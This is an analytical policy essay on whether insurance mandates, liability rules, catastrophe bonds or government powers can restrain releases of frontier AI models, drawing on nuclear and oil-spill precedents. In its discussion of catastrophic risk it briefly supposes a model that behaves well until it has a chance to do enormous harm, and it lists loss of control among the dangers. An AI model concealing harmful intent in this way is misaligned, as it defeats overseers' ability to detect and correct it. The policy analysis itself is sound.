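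Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about whether insurers can cover AI liability will prove exaggerated, and that AI insurance will grow as cyber insurance did. Schwarcz and Wolff could accept this prediction without changing their argument, because insurers can pay claims and make a profit while doing little to prevent the harm.

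### Where insurers are likelier to succeed

Trout has a stake in this dispute because his employer, AIUC, sells AI insurance, although he did the research before he joined and AIUC did not fund it. He concedes, among other things, that insurers sometimes get a better return from spending on lawyers than on safety. He thinks governments should address this by requiring companies to disclose incidents and by clarifying liability, which would leave lawyers less to hide or dispute. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers could also require a structured technical report on what went wrong before they settle a major claim.

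He also argues that crude premiums are better than none. Suppose the $500 million developer has a product that would earn $15 million a year before accident costs, with the same 2% chance of a $1 billion accident. Uninsured, it expects to lose $10 million a year to accidents, so it launches. If it had to pay a flat premium of $20 million, it would keep the product off the market, even though the insurer knew nothing about its safeguards. The premium would prevent a harmful deployment, but a developer with a more profitable product would pay it and launch.

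Trout expects the best results from insurance where a few large companies could cause rare disasters that hurt outsiders, who can't punish a company the way its customers can. A few large policyholders are also cheaper to inspect than thousands of small ones. Industry insiders told him that insurers pay far more attention to policies with limits above about $100 million. But high limits also increase moral hazard, so the policies that give an insurer the most reason to inspect a developer also do the most to weaken the developer's own incentive to prevent harm.

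Some types of insurer are also better at reducing losses than others. Mutuals do well because their policyholders own them and share the savings from fewer accidents. Specialists learn the industry, and an insurer without competitors doesn't have to worry that a rival will benefit from its research. Abraham and Schwarcz agree that specialised insurers can reduce losses.

A monopoly insurer might instead have an incentive to keep safety standards low where courts judge companies by the normal practice of their industry. If the insurer developed a better safeguard, courts might start to expect every developer to use it, and the insurer would have to pay more claims for those that didn't. Trout's answer is strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was as careful as its competitors.

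Nuclear power is his main example of success. The ratings that American Nuclear Insurers gives reactor sites agree fairly well with those of the federal regulator and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's safety body. The mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers only INPO members and uses INPO's inspections to help set premiums. Serious safety incidents at American plants have fallen by more than 90%.

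However, American Nuclear Insurers was already covering plant operators when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979. The operators founded the institute and the mutual only afterwards, because they had learned that one company's accident could damage them all. A federal regulator could also revoke their licences, and the institute once got a plant owner's chief executive removed by passing damaging information to that regulator. Insurance was part of an effective system, but we can't tell from this evidence how well insurance would have worked alone.

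### Criminals and expected rescues

Insurance can also change the behaviour of people who aren't party to the policy. Kidnappers may prefer victims with kidnap insurance because they expect a larger ransom, and ransomware gangs may prefer insured targets for the same reason. Parchomovsky and Siegelman examine such cases in *Third-Party Moral Hazard and the Problem of Insurance Externalities* (2022). Some anecdotal evidence suggests that kidnappings fell where governments banned kidnap insurance. Elsewhere, insurers have worked to limit the problem, and Trout reports that having only a few sellers of this cover helped them do so.

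A criminal who uses an AI model to attack a hospital is less likely to care whether the model's developer has insurance, since the developer isn't paying a ransom. The main difficulty is that criminals can switch to another model. Suppose the $8 million safeguard stops people from using a model for hacking, and the developer's risk falls from 2% to 1% as before. If 0.6 percentage points of that risk moves to a competitor's model, the public gains only 0.4 points, worth $4 million. The first developer's insurer still saves $10 million and will want the safeguard anyway. An insurer that covered both developers would see its total risk fall by only 0.4 points, so it would have reason to require the safeguard of both. No insurer could require it of someone who had downloaded a model and removed its safeguards.

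Companies may also take less care if they expect the government to rescue them, a problem economists call charity hazard. The developer that can pay $1 billion buys the safeguard because it would bear the whole loss. If it expects the government to cover more than $200 million of that loss, the safeguard is no longer worth its price. Even without a bailout, the government might rescue the company by looking after the victims, sending its own specialists to contain the damage, or helping the company recover with cheap loans and new contracts.

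Trout thinks this danger is growing, because American administrations of both parties increasingly treat AI as critical to the economy and national security. A disaster could instead bring harsh regulation, and a developer that feared this would have more reason to be careful. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services but seem to have received limited direct help.

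Insurance could correct the problem if the policy paid first and the premium depended on the developer's risk. The developer would then save $10 million by installing the safeguard, whatever it expected from the government. But a company that expects a free rescue has little reason to buy the policy. Insurers can also come to expect a rescue. Under the American terrorism insurance programme, the government promises to share large losses and charges insurers nothing in advance. Trout cites evidence that insurers in this programme took less care than those in comparable foreign schemes.

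### Whether an insurer could delay a release

Developers compete to release the most capable model first, and a safeguard may delay a release as well as cost money. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $183 million a day. If a new model added 10% to that, each day of delay would cost about $18 million. A safeguard that saved $10 million a year in premiums would not be worth a one-day delay, even if the safeguard itself were free.

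Bigger policies would give the insurer more influence, but perhaps not enough. On the same assumptions, a 30-day delay would cost about $550 million. With $20 billion of cover, the premium saving would match that cost only if the insurer believed that waiting would lower the chance of a total loss by almost three percentage points. The calculation also leaves out the customers a developer might lose permanently to a faster competitor.

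Trout recognises that if insurers could act only through fair premiums, developers would face the same trade-off between speed and safety as before. He thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would behave much the same if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. He puts more hope in insurers requiring minimum safeguards, because an insurer doesn't care which of its customers wins the race. If one insurer covered all the leading developers and required the same tests of each, none would fall behind the others by doing them.

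A shared insurer could also catch some mistakes. Suppose five developers each have a dangerous model, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. Trout calls this the unilateralist's curse, and it affects well-meaning companies as much as greedy ones. If a single insurer, just as error-prone as the developers, also had to approve each release and made one judgement for all five, the chance would be below 10%. The insurer might block some safe models by mistake, which developers would call unacceptable.

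The insurer would need to hear about a release before it happened. A liability policy usually runs for a year, and in that time a developer may release several models that did not exist when the underwriter set the premium. War-risk policies similarly require shipowners to give notice before a ship enters a listed area. An AI policy could require notice, and new terms, before the release of each model above some level of capability. The underwriter would then have to decide within days, using tests run mostly by the developer.

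Even with such a clause, the most the insurer could threaten is to withdraw cover. A leading developer that expected to earn hundreds of millions of dollars from an earlier release could let the policy lapse and release the model uninsured.

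## Making insurance a condition of deployment

No law requires frontier developers to buy insurance, so they can release a model without it. Governments do require insurance from tanker owners and nuclear operators. They decided who must pay for an accident, made that party insure, and gave officials the means to stop anyone uninsured from operating.

### The certificate on a tanker

The 1992 Civil Liability Convention makes a tanker's registered owner liable for oil pollution even if the owner did nothing wrong. It had 145 member states by March 2025, according to the *Explanatory Note* (2025) from the IOPC Funds, which compensate spill victims. The owner escapes liability only by proving that the cause was war, a grave natural disaster, sabotage by an outsider, or a government's failure to maintain lights and other navigation aids. Victims generally can't claim against the crew, the charterer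 or the ship's manager, so the owner is clearly the one who needs insurance.

An owner whose tanker carries more than 2,000 tonnes of oil must hold insurance, or a similar guarantee, up to the convention's limit on liability. The limit rises with the ship's size to a maximum of about $119 million. A government confirms the cover and issues a certificate, which the ship carries. Ports in member states require the certificate even from ships registered in non-member states, so an uninsured owner has few places to load or deliver oil. The certificate proves only that the ship is insured, and inspectors check its safety under other treaties.

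Two international funds pay when the owner's insurance runs out. The 1992 Fund raises the total available to about $270 million, and the Supplementary Fund, which 33 states have joined, raises it to about $997 million. Companies that receive more than 150,000 tonnes of oil a year by sea finance both funds at a flat rate per tonne. If a tanker of 100,000 gross tons caused $1.2 billion of damage in a country that belongs to both funds, the owner's insurer would pay about $86 million, the 1992 Fund $184 million and the Supplementary Fund $727 million, leaving victims about $203 million short. No spill has yet been large enough to need the Supplementary Fund.

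The treaty text, in IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025), lets victims claim directly from the insurer. The insurer can't refuse to pay them because the owner broke a condition of the policy, unless the owner caused the damage deliberately. An insurer that wants to end the cover early must normally give the authorities three months' notice, whereas a war underwriter gives seven days or 72 hours. These rules protect people on the coast but give the insurer less control over which ships operate. If a law copied them for AI, victims would still be paid when a developer had switched off a required safeguard, but an insurer that lost confidence in a model would have to keep covering it for three months.

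The oil-spill compensation system has gaps. If a missile near Hormuz had caused a spill, neither the tanker's owner nor the funds would have owed the victims anything, because the rules exempt both from liability for acts of war. State-owned ships in commercial service can carry a government certificate instead of insurance, according to IMO's *International Convention on Civil Liability for Oil Pollution Damage (CLC)*. An insurance certificate also gives little assurance if nobody checks the insurer named on it. Comité Maritime International's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds* reports that in November 2025 the funds' director urged governments to verify insurers and certificates, amid concern about unsafe and uninsured tankers such as those in the shadow fleet.

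### Nuclear reactors and the Price-Anderson Act

Private insurers would not cover the first American nuclear plants on their own, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act. The operator of a commercial reactor must prove it has liability cover to get and keep its federal licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can therefore stop an uninsured plant from running.

The first layer of cover is a policy of about $500 million per site from American Nuclear Insurers. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country pays an assessment for each of its reactors. Trout and colleagues put this second layer at about $13 billion, but the maximum assessment set in 2023, about $158 million for each of roughly 95 reactors, would bring it to about $15 billion. Operators pay nothing into this layer in advance, and they have never had to pay an assessment, because the liability claims from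 Three Mile Island came to only about $71 million.

The act guarantees no particular sum above the two layers, although CSIS describes the federal government as standing behind both. It caps what the industry owes and leaves Congress to decide how to compensate the remaining victims. In 1957, by contrast, insurers covered $60 million and the government promised up to $500 million more. Congress later replaced that promise with the operators' assessments, so a state backstop can be temporary if an industry grows large enough to take over the coverage.

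Operators must also carry about $1.06 billion of insurance to stabilise and clean up their own plants. They usually buy it from their mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Both insurers use inspections to set premiums. Either could close a plant by withdrawing its cover, but only because a regulator with its own inspectors would enforce the insurance requirement.

### What a developer would have to pay for

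Weil and Arnold point out that an insurance mandate would not work if courts rarely held AI developers liable. According to Noema, current law requires victims to prove that the developer neglected a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. Frontier AI has few such precautions, so developers could win many of these cases. Insurers would then have little reason to inspect the developers they cover.

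Tanker owners and nuclear operators can't rely on this defence. In 2024, Trout proposed similar rules for AI events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer alone would be strictly liable, so a hospital that used the model and the cloud company that hosted it would not need to insure against the same loss. The law would also cap the developer's liability. Trout accepts that a cap weakens the incentive to take care, but expects a high cap to have little effect, because beyond a certain point more liability probably won't lead to more precautions.

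Clear liability has helped insurers before. In the 1910s, American states made employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. Trout reports that injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945 as insurers employed inspectors and safety engineers, though better machinery probably contributed too.

The policy analyst Dean Ball proposes offering developers less liability in return for more scrutiny. Private bodies authorised by the government would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Participation would be voluntary. This might attract companies that would fight a mandate, but it would also leave insurers with less to insure. The $8 million safeguard in the previous section saved a fully liable developer $10 million a year. If 60% of that saving came from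 preventing misuse, a certified developer would save only $4 million, and would install the safeguard only if the certifier required it.

### Auditors or insurers

Several American bills would rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private auditors that a government licenses to check AI companies against safety goals. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and fellow of the Institute for Law & AI, objects in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that the companies would usually choose and pay their own auditors. Weil compares these auditors to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which competed for business from the issuers whose securities they rated. A developer could similarly look for the most lenient auditor.

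Weil would make developers buy liability insurance and let the insurers do the checking. An insurer could hire the same experts as an auditor, but would lose its own money if they missed something. The government would set the minimum cover and make sure insurers could pay claims, which requires no expertise in AI. Policies would run for a year and cover all of a developer's operations. Insurers would reassess the risk if the developer began a new frontier training run, found unexpected capabilities or decided to publish a model's weights (the numbers that make it work). They could then account for models that did not exist when they set the premium.

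CSIS replies that IVOs, unlike the rating agencies, would need a public licence, and that the Connecticut and Ohio schemes bar IVO staff from owning shares in the companies they check. An insurer could also use an IVO's findings while still risking its own capital. Fathom, which sponsored the CSIS paper, developed the IVO idea. The reply does not address Weil's main worry, because an auditor with no shares in a developer still wants to be hired again.

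But insurers compete for customers too, and cyber insurers often did so by asking few questions. Because catastrophes are rare, a careless insurer could collect premiums for a decade and look as competent as a careful one. Weil concedes that insurers would have no more at stake than paid auditors when a catastrophe is very unlikely and too large for them to cover. He therefore proposes making insurers disclose their risk assessments, holding them liable for false ones, and keeping public oversight of the most extreme risks.

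### Trout's narrow mandate

Trout thinks a badly designed mandate would change very little. If the law required developers and deployers to carry $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm, insurers would compete to sell it. They would exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed, and would wait for claims instead of studying the risk. Google and Microsoft could meet the requirement through their own captive insurers.

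His own proposal covers only the few developers at the frontier and only specified catastrophes. Each developer would need a policy of about $2 billion or more, and the insurer could not exclude biological or nuclear harm, the failure of critical infrastructure, or systemic failures among AI agents. The insurer would need a high financial rating and could not be the developer's own captive insurer.

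Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell such a policy. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but he expects the market to fail to supply cover well above $500 million. He doesn't want a mandate to halt AI development simply because no policy is on sale. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, and threaten to make insurers set up a joint pool if the developers didn't. Premiums would be higher in the pool, which gives developers a reason to form the mutual.

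At a premium of 6% to 10% of coverage, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. Most of that is the cost of capital, since keeping $2 billion available costs $160 million a year at the 8% charge used earlier. Five developers in a mutual could contribute $400 million each and share the $2 billion, assuming only one would have a catastrophe at a time. Even the highest annual premium would be little more than a day's revenue for Anthropic.

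To stop a release, the mutual would therefore need the power to refuse cover. Trout notes that American insurers are exempt from much of federal antitrust law, but not from its ban on boycotts, so a mutual could not exclude a developer arbitrarily. If four developers refused to insure a fifth just before it launched a better model, the fifth would probably sue, and a court would have to decide whether the four were worried about safety or competition. The members might instead agree to be lenient with one another, since all of them want to release models.

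### Losses above the first policy

Developers could also share liability directly, as nuclear operators do. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a proposal to make each frontier company pay part of the cost of a catastrophe that another one causes, which would give companies a reason to monitor each other and share safety research. They might also form a mutual insurer, as many large American law firms have done even though they compete and could buy insurance elsewhere.

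The nuclear scheme spreads the cost of an accident over about 95 reactors, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. If five shared a $13 billion layer, each would owe $2.6 billion. CSIS describes an AI version that Trout and colleagues sketched, with about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions of dollars. A $20 billion pool would cost each of the five $4 billion. Anthropic could afford that, but a smaller developer might go bankrupt and leave the others to pay its share.

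Investors could provide some of the money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds like those that insurers sell to cover hurricanes. Investors put money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets. The developer pays them interest, and if a defined disaster happens, their money helps pay for the damage. Because the money is set aside in advance, victims don't depend on an insurer staying solvent.

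The article assumes an expected loss of 2% a year. Investors would want a 2% base rate plus four to six times the expected loss, so the bonds would pay 10% to 14% interest. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their $50 million would support bonds worth about $350 million to $500 million. Each developer's interest rate would rise or fall with an independent index of its safety practices. However, nobody knows whether 2% is right, and unlike a hurricane bond, which doesn't make hurricanes more likely, this protection might lead developers to take more risks. The bonds could also be slow to pay, because a court ruling on the damage would be an accurate trigger but could take years, and a faster, reliable trigger is difficult to define.

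Bonds would stop a release only if a regulator made them a condition of a licence and investors refused to buy them. The article says weak demand would be informative, because it could mean the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. Weak demand could also mean that investors feared losing money on the bonds at the same time as their technology shares collapsed.

The government could insure losses larger than insurers and investors will cover. Trout (2024) proposes an AI Disaster Insurance Program that would be compulsory for developers whose models exceeded a computing-power threshold. They would pay a fee for each training run, based mainly on the computing power it used. The fee would be charged in advance, unlike under the American terrorism programme, and would discourage the largest runs. But two developers that used the same computing power would pay the same fee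 even if one was much more careful, as with the flat charge on each tonne of oil.

| Proposal | Who must take part | Harms covered | Amount | Who carries the risk | What could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trout's narrow mandate | A few frontier developers | Named catastrophes | About $2 billion or more each | A mutual or compulsory pool | Refusal of cover, if a regulator enforces the mandate |
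| Weil's insurers as verifiers | Frontier developers | Harms that private capital can pay for | A minimum set by government | Licensed insurers | Conditions or refusal, if a regulator enforces the mandate |
| Catastrophe bonds | Nobody, unless a licence requires them | Disasters defined in the bond | $350 million to $500 million at first | Investors | Unsold bonds, if a licence requires them |
| AI Disaster Insurance Program | Developers above a computing threshold | Catastrophes too large to insure privately | Losses beyond private cover | Government | The fee, if a developer can't or won't pay it |

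### What governments require now

No law in force in December 2026 appears to require frontier developers to insure against the harm their models do. New York and Illinois require them to have outside audits, and Illinois also requires reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in July 2025. Neither the EU's AI Act nor its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, requires insurance. Driverless cars are a partial exception, since California requires companies that test them to have $5 million of insurance, a bond or proof that they can insure themselves.

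American legislators have shown more interest in verification. Connecticut will let its consumer-protection department license up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) in a pilot from July 2027. Companies can choose whether to use them, and a certificate will count as evidence in court. California's SB 813, which would have shielded certified developers from liability, failed in 2026. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed IVOs, and Weil says that only an amendment would be needed to link this to insurance. An article in Fortune (2026) argues that independent verification would let insurance markets emerge even without a mandate.

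CSIS wants to use insurance to speed up the adoption of AI. Its recommendations include a national incident database and a deadline for insurers to state whether each type of policy covers AI, similar to what Lloyd's did for cyber losses from 2020. CSIS would prepare a federal backstop but introduce it in stages, once there were enough data to design it. The paper contrasts American insurers' exclusions with guidelines that four Chinese government bodies issued in March 2026, which made AI a priority for specialised insurance.

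These measures could help a clinic that gives up an AI tool because its insurance policy excludes the tool, but they would not require a frontier developer to buy insurance. Expanding coverage can also conflict with restricting dangerous deployments, because a backstop that makes insurers willing to cover more AI also gives them less reason to refuse the dangerous cases.

### Objections to a mandate

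CSIS acknowledges that letting insurers set safety standards is uncomfortable, because nobody elects them and they need only consider their own losses. State regulators check that insurers can pay claims, but generally don't tell them which risks to accept. CSIS replies that Congress has often been too slow to regulate new technology, and that cyber insurers set the standards companies actually followed. This argument is weaker when insurance is mandatory. A company that dislikes a cyber insurer can find another or go without, but under Trout's proposal a monopoly insurer's refusal could amount to a ban. The law could require the insurer to offer every developer a price, as California's FAIR Plan does for homeowners. But the insurer could then block deployment only through its price, which is unlikely to stop the richest developers.

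A mandate could also protect those developers from competition. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act applied to developers of cutting-edge models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A premium of $120 million to $200 million would cost a company just above that line 24% to 40% of its revenue. Trout suggests that the required cover could rise with a developer's activity. He also argues that banning captives would help smaller companies, because the largest companies would have to join the same mutual instead of insuring themselves and leaving the rest without affordable cover. Scaling the requirement would probably help, but a small developer can still train a dangerous model, and it would then have less cover and fewer assets to pay victims.

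Backstops raise the problem of expected rescues described in the previous section. To address it, CSIS would use federal money only above the industry's own layers, so that developers and insurers lose their own money first. Developers would still gain from precautions that made an accident less likely, but they would save nothing by limiting the damage above those layers.

No policy comes close to covering the worst disasters. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, 8,000 times Trout's $2 billion. He argues that many of the precautions that prevent insurable losses also prevent larger ones. For example, better containment would have helped in OpenAI's accidental breach of Hugging Face, and would also help against a more dangerous model. His argument is plausible for security and containment, but less so for a model that behaves well until it has the chance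 to do enormous harm, because an insurer would get no warning from ordinary claims.

For these risks, Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages after near misses, large enough to reflect the disaster that almost happened. Suppose a developer's conduct creates a 1-in-1,000 chance a year of a $1 trillion catastrophe and a 1-in-50 chance of a near miss. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $1 billion a year. If the developer could never pay for the catastrophe itself, damages would have to be $50 billion per near miss to make it bear that expected harm. Insurers could cover only a small part of $50 billion, though Anthropic could pay it. A court would also have to estimate how close the disaster had been, with no more data than an underwriter has.

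Foreign developers are harder to reach, but a country could borrow a method from the oil convention, under which ports check every tanker's certificate, whatever flag it flies. It could require a certificate from any company that sold access to a frontier model there, and make cloud hosts and business customers check it. This wouldn't work for open-weight models, which users download and run on their own machines. If the developer was within reach of the law, the insurer could refuse cover before publication, but nobody could recall the copies afterwards. A developer abroad with no assets in the country could ignore the mandate, and customers who wanted a cheaper model might switch to an uninsured one.

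### Blocking a release directly

A government can stop a model without insurers. The Trump administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 in June 2026. The same month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a permanent system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Outside experts would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release it judged unacceptably dangerous on these grounds, with safeguards against political favouritism.

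A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would give the government less power. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence.

An official with Amodei's powers could stop a developer that was rich enough to do without insurance. The official wouldn't need a premium high enough to match the profits from an early launch, or have to wait for a victim to win a lawsuit, and could also consider harm above any policy's limit. But officials don't lose their own money when they misjudge a risk, and they may favour a company that the government depends on. They would also find it as hard as underwriters do to test models for these dangers.

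The government might rarely be able to meet the standard in Anthropic's draft. A 1% chance of a catastrophe in the coming year would be hard to present to a judge as imminent. An insurer could act on the same estimate by raising the premium, requiring another month of tests or declining the risk, without having to prove anything. An insurance mandate could therefore restrain some releases that the government couldn't block under the draft. But it would need a public authority able to order an uninsured model offline, and courts would probably expect that authority to hear the developer's appeal.
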